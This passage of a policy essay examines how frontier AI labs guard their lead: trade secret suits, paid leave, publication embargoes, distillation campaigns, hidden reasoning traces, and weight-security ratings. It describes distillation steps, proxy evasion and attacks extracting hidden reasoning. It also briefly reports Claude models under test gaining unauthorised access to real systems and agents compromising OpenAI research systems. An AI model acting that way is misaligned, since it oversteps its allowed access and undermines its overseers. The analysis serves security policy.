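Trade secret law acts after the loss, which is a serious weakness if a lab needs only a few months' lead. xAI's suit against OpenAI took about nine months to reach its final dismissal. If a lab wanted a nine-month lead to repair software, the lead would be gone by the time a similar suit ended, and any money the court awarded could compensate shareholders but not restore it.

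Trade secret law is also harder to enforce against someone who has left the country. US law covers some thefts completed abroad, especially if part of the crime took place in the United States, but a US court can't easily get a laptop in Beijing searched or stop its owner from working there. Ding was still in the United States when the authorities acted. An engineer who leaves before anyone notices the theft, and never returns, faces much less legal risk.

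Damages may also be too small to deter a company willing to take the risk. Suppose a stolen recipe is worth $100 million to a rival. If a court sets damages at that gain and finds the theft wilful and malicious, the DTSA lets it add up to twice that amount, for a total of up to $300 million. Even then, the rival comes out ahead on average unless its chance of losing in court is above one in three. The chance might be that high for copied code with a clear trail, but it is probably close to zero for something a new colleague mentioned over lunch.

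Defenders of these lawsuits can reply that the suits change how companies hire long before a verdict. Li lost a job at OpenAI even though OpenAI won its case. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise AI companies to have new recruits certify that they hold nothing confidential from a former employer. They also recommend monitoring valuable employees more closely when they are selling shares or looking for other jobs. xAI arranged Li's share sales itself, so it had one of these warning signs before he allegedly uploaded a file.

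A suit by Apple better supports the reply. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees, alleging a coordinated scheme to obtain secrets for OpenAI's consumer devices (Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). In August, Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information (Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit, though the defendants have agreed to a forensic inspection (The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026)).

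Unlike xAI, Apple has gained access to some of OpenAI's records. In October, a judge told OpenAI to produce certain documents faster and called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken" (Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). Later that month, OpenAI had to disclose more about its employees' use of devices and its recruitment practices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). OpenAI has accused a former employee of giving Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

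A case like this gives every lab a reason to keep other companies' files off its machines, because no company wants a competitor's lawyers reading its recruiters' messages. But this mostly protects files. A recruit can still truthfully sign a certificate, hand over a clean laptop and spend the next year applying what the old lab learned. Rules against discussing past work would protect more, but after the June ruling a hiring lab has little legal reason to adopt strict ones.

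### Paying people to wait or stay

Paid leave delays a researcher from using what they remember, as well as any files they took, at a rival. How much leave a lab needs depends on how soon the rival would have caught up anyway. In the earlier example, the recipe had to stay secret for four months, so if someone who knows it leaves one month in, three months of leave is enough.

Faster research can lengthen or shorten the leave a lab needs. If agents cut the rival's building time from six months to two, the lab needs seven months of leave. If they also bring independent discovery forward from month ten to month six, it needs only three again. A standard one-year leave would be much longer than needed in all of these cases, although a lab can't know the rival's dates and may want some margin.

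A large lab can afford the wages during leave. If 20 people who know the recipe leave in a year, and each costs $1 million a year, seven months of leave costs about $12 million. The researchers may lose more than the lab does, because their field changes every month and they would be away for seven. Some will refuse to join a lab that requires this leave. Leave also depends on trust, because a person at home can still talk to a future employer.

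In California, a lab can offer paid leave but can't force anyone to take it, and a bonus that people must repay if they join a competitor would probably violate the ban on non-competes. Labs there rely more on retention pay, usually shares that employees receive gradually as long as they stay. The cases of the two engineers accused of taking or seeking secrets show the limits of retention pay. Abdulrahman Alfozan, accused of planting the recorder at OpenAI, allegedly meant to stay until his stock had vested. If so, the shares kept him at OpenAI, with his access, without making him loyal. xAI said it had arranged Li's second share sale partly to keep him, but he resigned three days after the money arrived.

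Letting people change employers also has benefits. A common explanation for Silicon Valley's success is that engineers there could take what they had learned to a better company or start their own. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and a strict non-compete might have delayed or prevented that. Mobility also spreads methods for making models safer, and it lets researchers leave a lab whose decisions they object to. Labs benefit from mobility when they hire, so a rule that delayed every departure would also delay their own recruits. The leading lab has the most to gain from such a rule, because its departing employees know more that other labs want.

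The case for paid leave is therefore strongest when only a few people know an insight that must stay secret for a definite purpose. If five researchers know a recipe, each could accept four months' leave with little effect on the wider job market. If 200 people know it, the lab has to restrict much of its research staff, and it would do better to reduce the number who know it before anyone resigns.

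## What papers, products and model outputs give away

Trade secret law protects only what a lab keeps secret, and labs choose to reveal a lot. They publish papers, describe their new models, and sell the models' answers to millions of customers. A rival can lawfully read the papers and descriptions. It can also train its own model on the answers, although the labs' terms of service usually forbid this.

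### What the labs still publish

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, structure and training data mix. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 left all of this out, along with the hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally doesn't publish work on making models more capable because it doesn't want to speed up progress.

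Google published its research openly for longer. Its researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built the GPT models on it. *The Washington Post* reported that in February 2023 Google's head of AI told staff that papers would have to wait until the company had turned the work into products. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had since imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers there had to convince several colleagues before they could publish.

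Whether a six-month embargo is long enough depends on how fast rivals can use what they read. In the earlier example, the recipe had to stay secret for four months, so the embargo is long enough. If agents cut the rival's building time from six months to two, the recipe must stay secret for eight months, and the embargo ends too soon.

For most major models, labs also publish a system card, a report on what the model can do and what risks the lab found. It rarely describes how the lab trained the model, but rivals can learn from it which abilities are now achievable and roughly how large the improvement was.

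### How a demonstration narrows the search

A lab can help a rival just by showing that something works, even if it doesn't explain how. Suppose the rival has ten ideas for making a model reason better. Only one would work, and each takes two months to test. If the rival tests them one at a time in random order, it will take 11 months on average to find the one that works. It might give up after four or five failures, but a competitor's success is a strong reason to continue.

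Hints shorten the search even more. If the competitor mentions that it used reinforcement learning, and only three of the ten ideas involve that, the average search falls to four months. In the formula for the lead, a shorter search brings forward *d*, the month in which the rival would have found the idea independently.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models are the best-documented case. When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it disclosed in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through problems in a chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself before answering. The model's performance kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. On a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

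OpenAI published a few complete chains of thought as examples, but not the algorithm, the data or the amount of computing power. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, it released DeepSeek-R1's weights and a paper describing the method. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam, about level with the version of o1 then on sale.

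The core of the method is short. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward *r*, mainly for reaching the correct result. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage over the rest of the group:

advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

DeepSeek applied this to its R1-Zero model without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning, and the model's exam score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek didn't need to get the algorithm from OpenAI, having published it in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. But o1 probably gave DeepSeek confidence that the approach was worth a large training run.

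DeepSeek then disclosed much more than OpenAI had. Its paper even described failed attempts to search through a tree of possible solutions and to score each step of the reasoning. Within a week, a Berkeley group led by the graduate student Jiayi Pan reported that it had reproduced the basic effect in a small model on a number game for less than $30.

OpenAI's lead was longer than 130 days, because it began when the company first had the method internally. In November 2023, Reuters reported on a secret reasoning project at the company, known as Q*. If Q* was an early form of the same work, the lead was closer to 14 months, and most of that time passed before the public saw o1.

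Whether DeepSeek also copied OpenAI's models remains disputed. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of this. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the model R1 was built on had trained on web pages, some of which contain other models' output. R1-Zero's training supports DeepSeek's account, because its reward came from checking answers. So does the fact that OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning. But the underlying model could have learned a lot from GPT's ordinary answers, and outsiders can't tell whether it did without DeepSeek's training data.

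### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Labs do it to their own models all the time. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to give customers something faster and cheaper. She also described distillation by academics as common and largely accepted. What the labs object to is a competitor doing it to their models without permission, which usually takes four steps:

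1. The competitor writes a large number of requests that exercise the skill it wants, such as repairing software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to produce the answers that remain.

In the last step, training penalises the student by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student assigned to the teacher's next token. The penalty is 2.3 if that probability was 10% and 0.1 if it was 90%. Training on billions of tokens this way makes the student's writing more like the teacher's. The competitor can also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts, or to create tasks for the student to practise on with reinforcement learning.

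In its paper, DeepSeek measured how well this works by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the mathematics exam. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning instead, which works by trial and error, scored only 47.0%.

Copying a model through its answers has limits, however. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges at first rated the results highly, but these student models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. A student learns the skills that the requests exercise, as far as its own abilities allow. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights or architecture, and the answers don't reveal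 how the lab trained the teacher.

Anthropic argues that a student model made by illicit distillation is unlikely to have its teacher's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons.

### Anthropic's figures

The most detailed public accusations come from Anthropic, which does not offer its Claude models commercially in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, together had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, the company accused Alibaba in a letter of 10 June of a larger campaign, with over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

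The table compares these numbers with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its own students.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Multiple of 800,000 | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.2 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 4 | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
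| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 16 | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 36 | Not itemised in the reported part of the letter |

The comparison is rough, because some exchanges may have been ordinary use and a company would discard many answers. Still, three of the four campaigns were large enough to matter. The campaign attributed to DeepSeek was small by this measure, but 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could still improve a particular skill.

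Anthropic attributed the copying to specific labs using network addresses, account data and the timing of requests. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so a lab should assume that copying of a new model starts the day after release.

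OpenAI has made similar claims. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, it accused Chinese firms of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", as quoted in Mahmood's testimony. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

### The September 2026 advisory

The US government first took up the issue in April 2026, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" copying (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

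The agencies alleged that the companies disguised their requests by spreading them across the labs' own services, cloud providers and resellers that strip out information about the user, and by switching routes automatically when a lab blocked one. The companies also allegedly used a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The agencies considered distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them.

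Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and its base model, V3. At least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after both R1 and V3, so they could have contributed to later updates but not to the original R1, which caught up with o1. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and build on for free.

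The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring distilled data. The warning is fair, but DeepSeek had already stated in its V3 report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

The phrase "critical core" is hard to reconcile with the amount of data involved. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so even 10 billion distilled tokens would be only 0.05% of a 20-trillion-token training set. Distillation at that scale can't replace the initial training, but it can matter a great deal afterwards, when a lab uses a much smaller set of examples to turn a general model into a good coding model or agent. The accusation is more plausible for that stage than for the models as a whole.

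### What the accused companies reply

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment on the advisory. Moonshot had already denied speculation in July that its new Kimi K3 model was a distilled copy of existing models. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, credited a new architecture and training methods. It also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of K3's release, accepted that distillation could not account for the model's performance. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also said the evidence was lacking.

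Kratsios accused Moonshot of drawing on Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3. Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable and K3 had come out about 15 days apart, and joked that training a frontier model in that time would be a Guinness record (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). This is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but it could still have used them in the last rounds of training. The agencies say Moonshot also distilled several older Claude models.

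The Chinese government denies the accusations and defends the practice. In July, the commerce ministry rejected the claim about K3 while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). After the advisory, the foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and accused Washington of a double standard. The state newspaper *Global Times* added that the agencies had provided no evidence. It also repeated the ministry's claim that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026)).

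American companies may well have done so, but many Chinese labs publish their weights under licences that permit it. The reply is stronger on evidence. Anthropic has explained how it identified the accounts, but outsiders can't examine its logs, and records of requests don't show how much the answers improved anyone's model.

### Hiding the reasoning

Since o1, labs have hidden the chain of thought as one of their main defences against distillation. A student model trained on the reasoning can learn how the teacher reached its answer, including how it noticed and corrected mistakes. In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security work, student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

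Competitors have tried to get around this. Anthropic caught DeepSeek asking Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation, under way by the first week of July, to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. The operators manipulated the models through ordinary use, without breaking into a database or defeating any encryption.

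A month later, the security firm Xint published a related weakness it had found in August. Hidden reasoning from one OpenAI model could be passed to another, which would then reveal it. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the problem, deployed a fix on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. An earlier paper, *Stolen Thoughts*, had found a similar weakness at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI added protections against that weakness in August, but they didn't cover the route Xint found. Xint didn't train a model on the reasoning it recovered, so nobody knows how much a competitor would have gained.

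OpenAI now reports that the success rate in its internal test of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates held in practice, collecting 800,000 pieces of reasoning would take about 1.5 million attempts against the older model and 400 million against the newer one. A campaign of 400 million attempts would be far larger than any in the table, and a lab would have a good chance of noticing it. But the test can include only attacks that OpenAI has thought of, and the August protections had also looked adequate until Xint tried a different attack.

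Hiding the reasoning also hurts customers. O'Shei objects that people who run agents need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. A summary may leave out that sign. Even if a lab hid the reasoning completely, customers would still see the final answers, which are what they pay for.

### Finding the copiers

A lab can also try to keep distillers from getting answers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories fraudsters had exploited most. Stricter checks raise the cost of each account, but a reseller can replace the ones it loses. One network Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

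Rate limits, which cap how much one account can use, do little against such networks. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 per account. Many programmers use Claude more than that in a morning, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would have driven away paying customers.

Looking for patterns across accounts is more promising. Anthropic searches for huge numbers of similar requests that exercise the same narrow skill, and for accounts that share payment methods or act in coordination. It passes what it finds to other labs and cloud providers, because a company that spreads its requests over five services may look harmless on each. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a similar combination of detection, enforcement and changes to the models.

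The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. The Next Web objected that innocent customers would get worse answers and never know. This could happen even with a very good detector. Suppose a lab has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and it flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 distillers and about 10,000 ordinary customers. Customers can complain if the lab closes their accounts by mistake, but they may use subtly wrong code without noticing the errors.

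Watermarking instead helps a lab detect whether another model was trained on its outputs. At each point in the text, the lab uses a secret key to mark, say, half of the possible next words as favoured, and makes the model more likely to choose them. Ordinary text contains about 500 favoured words in every 1,000. If watermarked text contains 600, the difference is more than six standard deviations, far too large to be chance. A student trained on such text learns a weaker form of the same bias. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected this bias with high confidence even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked.

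This doesn't prevent copying, but it could supply the evidence that was missing from the argument over K3. A lab could test a rival's model and publish the result. However, a distiller can have another model rewrite the answers first, which weakens the watermark. Watermarks also work poorly on computer code, where there is often only one sensible next word, and coding is one of the skills distillers seem to want most.

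### Selling a model or keeping it internal

The only complete defence against distillation by outsiders is not to let them use the model. The lab can still use it for its own research, but the model earns nothing directly, and labs need income to pay for the next one. Investors have noticed the problem too. Osmonbekov (*Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, 2026) asked how well a lab can defend its lead over China when US export controls don't cover distillation.

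A lab that needs a lead for a limited time can estimate the cost of delaying a model's release. Suppose the lab needs nine months to repair widely used software, and a rival needs two months to distil the relevant skill once the model is on sale. The lab can release the model in month seven and still keep its lead until month nine. If sales would bring in $500 million a month, waiting from month one to month seven costs $3 billion. Releasing the model in month one would avoid that cost, but the lead in that skill would end in month three.

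The choice is easier if the lab's product refuses to use the skills the lab wants to protect. Distillation copies only what appears in a model's outputs, so distilling a model that refuses to look for software flaws transfers little of that skill, though it works well for general programming. This protection depends on the model refusing reliably, and the refusals also affect customers with legitimate reasons to ask.

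A lab can also distil its best model into a weaker one that is cheaper to run, and sell that instead. Rivals can then copy only the weaker model's answers. But the lab loses sales if competitors offer their best models, and in a close race it may not be able to withhold its own for long.

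## How secure the leading labs are today

A lab that keeps its best model off the market gives up income for nothing if someone steals the weights. Outsiders have little evidence of how well the leading labs protect their model weights. Most of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of it comes from the two companies or from anonymous sources familiar with them.

### The ratings reported in December 2026

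On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A lab at level 3 should be able to stop a criminal syndicate, but not a capable state.

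Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, said the two labs were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". To improve, she said, they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the labs. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs could do much more and that the law should require them to.

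Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters said it could not verify the newspaper's report.

The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the rating was too low. Reviewers without access rely on what a company publishes and what people tell them, so they may miss a good defence that the company keeps quiet about, or a weakness such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. RAND's levels require adequate protection in every category, so one hidden weakness can lower the whole rating, while one hidden defence raises it only if nothing else is missing. A lack of access could therefore easily make a rating too generous, unless the reviewers assumed that any defence they couldn't see did not exist.

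### What Anthropic leaves out of scope

Anthropic's own account is largely consistent with the rating. The company regularly reports on the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) listed weight security among the measures that should block a misbehaving model, and an appendix covered security against thieves.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, summarises that appendix. Anthropic aims to protect its weights from cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders, as well as states that combine "zero-day" flaws (ones the software's maker doesn't yet know about) into new forms of attack. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

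Anthropic's February risk report used "sophisticated insider" for anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. That includes an ordinary engineer with the right job, not just a trained spy. The table lists the February scope alongside the RAND grades that seem to fit best.

| Attacker | In scope in February 2026? | Closest RAND grade |
|---|---|---|
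| Cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Yes | Up to OC3 |
| Insiders who can't get access to systems that process weights | Yes | Up to OC3 |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No | OC3 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No | OC4 |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | OC4 and OC5 |

RAND's level 3 is also meant to stop a lone insider. Anthropic's stated aim in February therefore covered only part of level 3, which roughly matches "at or just below". (Anthropic's own standard, AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, is different from RAND's level 3.) But the stated aim covers only what Anthropic is prepared to promise, and its defences may still stop some other attackers.

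### Ten controls and their hidden caveats

Anthropic lists ten main controls on its weights, and they work better against outsiders than insiders. Suppose, for example, that a gang lures an engineer to a fake login page. The engineer's physical security key works only with the real site, so the gang gets nothing useful. If the gang instead steals a privileged account's login session, the session expires within an hour, and Anthropic's systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. The gang could try to work from the engineer's laptop, but only approved software runs there. Even if it got past that control, a second employee would have to approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data would slow the copying.

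An engineer who already works with the weights has the key, the laptop and the right location. Most of the remaining protection comes from a second person's approval, restrictions on where the weights can be stored, limits on outgoing data, and software that looks for unusual activity. These are serious obstacles, but a patient insider knows how colleagues approve requests and what normal activity looks like.

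All this assumes that the controls work as described. In the August report, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, then redacted the caveats from the public version without revealing which controls they applied to. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details that could help attackers. But readers can't tell whether a caveat concerns one old server or exempts a whole research cluster from the data limits.

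Anthropic expects the weights to become harder to protect, because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and because AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. It also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes the other ways to obtain a model's abilities. A rival that can no longer get accounts, or learn much from its models' answers, has more reason to steal the weights, so measures against distillation may increase the number of serious attempts.

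Anthropic also disclosed that some of its other safeguards had failed for long periods. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters that should stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped any record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later checked stored transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

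In another failure, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to models including the powerful Mythos Preview for about two weeks, long enough to collect a lot of answers. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out and said they had not reached any weights.

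### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's security comes from people who have worked there. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

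Gladstone AI, a consultancy working for the US State Department, similarly reported in March 2024 that many technical staff at several labs privately thought security was too weak to resist a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. Both accounts predate most of the measures now in place, so they are poor evidence of the labs' current security.

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, relies mainly on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said employees had raised concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping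 up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

Their most specific complaint was about the "monorepo", a single repository that held most of OpenAI's code. Anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. For the projects stored there, this resembles ISL1, the lowest of RAND's levels for protecting insights.

The repository's size and complexity once gave it some protection, because an intruder could spend weeks looking for anything valuable, but an AI agent can now search it much faster. Internal AI tools create a similar risk for documents. According to a court filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, used such a tool to find out which company officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

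OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all its code, the weights or other critical details of its models. It has also restricted access to sensitive research documents, many of which it used to keep on GitHub and Slack. A spokesperson called OpenAI one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said it invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states.

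The complaints and the reply could both be true, since OpenAI could have restricted access to its newest methods while leaving thousands of older or smaller improvements open to most engineers. Whether this endangers its lead depends on where it keeps things like the training recipe from the earlier example, which outsiders don't know. The sources were anonymous, and some may have been describing the company as it was years ago. But OpenAI would hardly have needed to restrict the documents if they had already been well protected.

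In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. A month earlier, OpenAI had discovered that agents had compromised its research systems, although Reuters did not connect the two events. Reassigning that many engineers suggests that OpenAI considered its security problems serious. Improvements on this scale take time, so it is too early to know how much the work has helped.

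### What the labs' safety frameworks promise

Most leading labs have published a safety framework that describes how they will handle dangerous AI capabilities. These frameworks usually include some promise about security, but the promises differ so much that they are hard to compare.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the easiest policy to check because it uses RAND's scale. The February 2025 version recommended level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that could fully automate a research team's work. A doubling of research pace like the one METR estimated at Anthropic would arguably call for level 3 already. But Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers did the same. The December ratings covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show whether Google meets its own recommendation.

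OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lists security practices for models with "High" capability, such as strict access management, supply chain checks and independent audits, but doesn't use RAND's levels. In its 2025 framework, xAI instead promised enough security to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. Like Anthropic's commitment, this leaves out state attackers.

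In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised that only a small number of experts would have access to its most dangerous models, and that it would protect those models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. A company could keep the second promise at almost any level of security, since it can decide for itself what is practicable.

Anthropic describes its framework as voluntary. Earlier versions listed specific controls required for its more capable models, but the company found the lists too rigid and dropped them. The change leaves engineers free to replace an outdated control, but gives outsiders fewer fixed promises to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes rules for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them.

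Several leading Chinese labs, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish the weights of their main models, so a thief has no reason to steal those. They can still lose unreleased models and research methods. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that covered data and infrastructure security. A month later, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz got in touch. This was a basic mistake that even an amateur could exploit, but one exposed database is weak evidence of how well DeepSeek protects its research now.

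### Why a clean record proves little

No leading lab has publicly reported that a foreign state stole the weights of its best model. This is weak evidence of good security, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the lab may not notice the theft. Google, for example, took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads.

How reassuring a clean record is depends on how likely the lab was to notice a theft. Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the record, that someone stole the weights during the year, and *q* the chance that the lab would have noticed. If it noticed nothing, the chance that a theft happened anyway is

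*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

Suppose *p* is 20%, an assumption chosen only for illustration.

| Chance that the lab would notice a theft | Chance of a theft if it noticed nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

A year with no detected thefts is reassuring if a lab would notice nine thefts in ten, but it is almost no evidence of security if the lab would notice only one in ten. The same lab may catch most thefts by criminals but few by a state's best hackers, whom Anthropic puts out of scope.

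Statements by the labs need similar care. A company has an interest in appearing secure to customers, investors and regulators, so an admission of weakness deserves more trust than a reassurance. Anthropic's statement that it can't stop sophisticated insiders is credible partly because it is embarrassing. (Its claim that no other developer can either is more convenient, and Anthropic can't see inside its rivals.)

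A dispute in the summer of 2026 concerned three incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had let the models reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". The company also assured Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour. His office replied in a follow-up letter that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate that claim while the company withheld the logs.

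### What the accord's auditors could add

Auditors with inside access could fill some of these gaps. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed an agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary.

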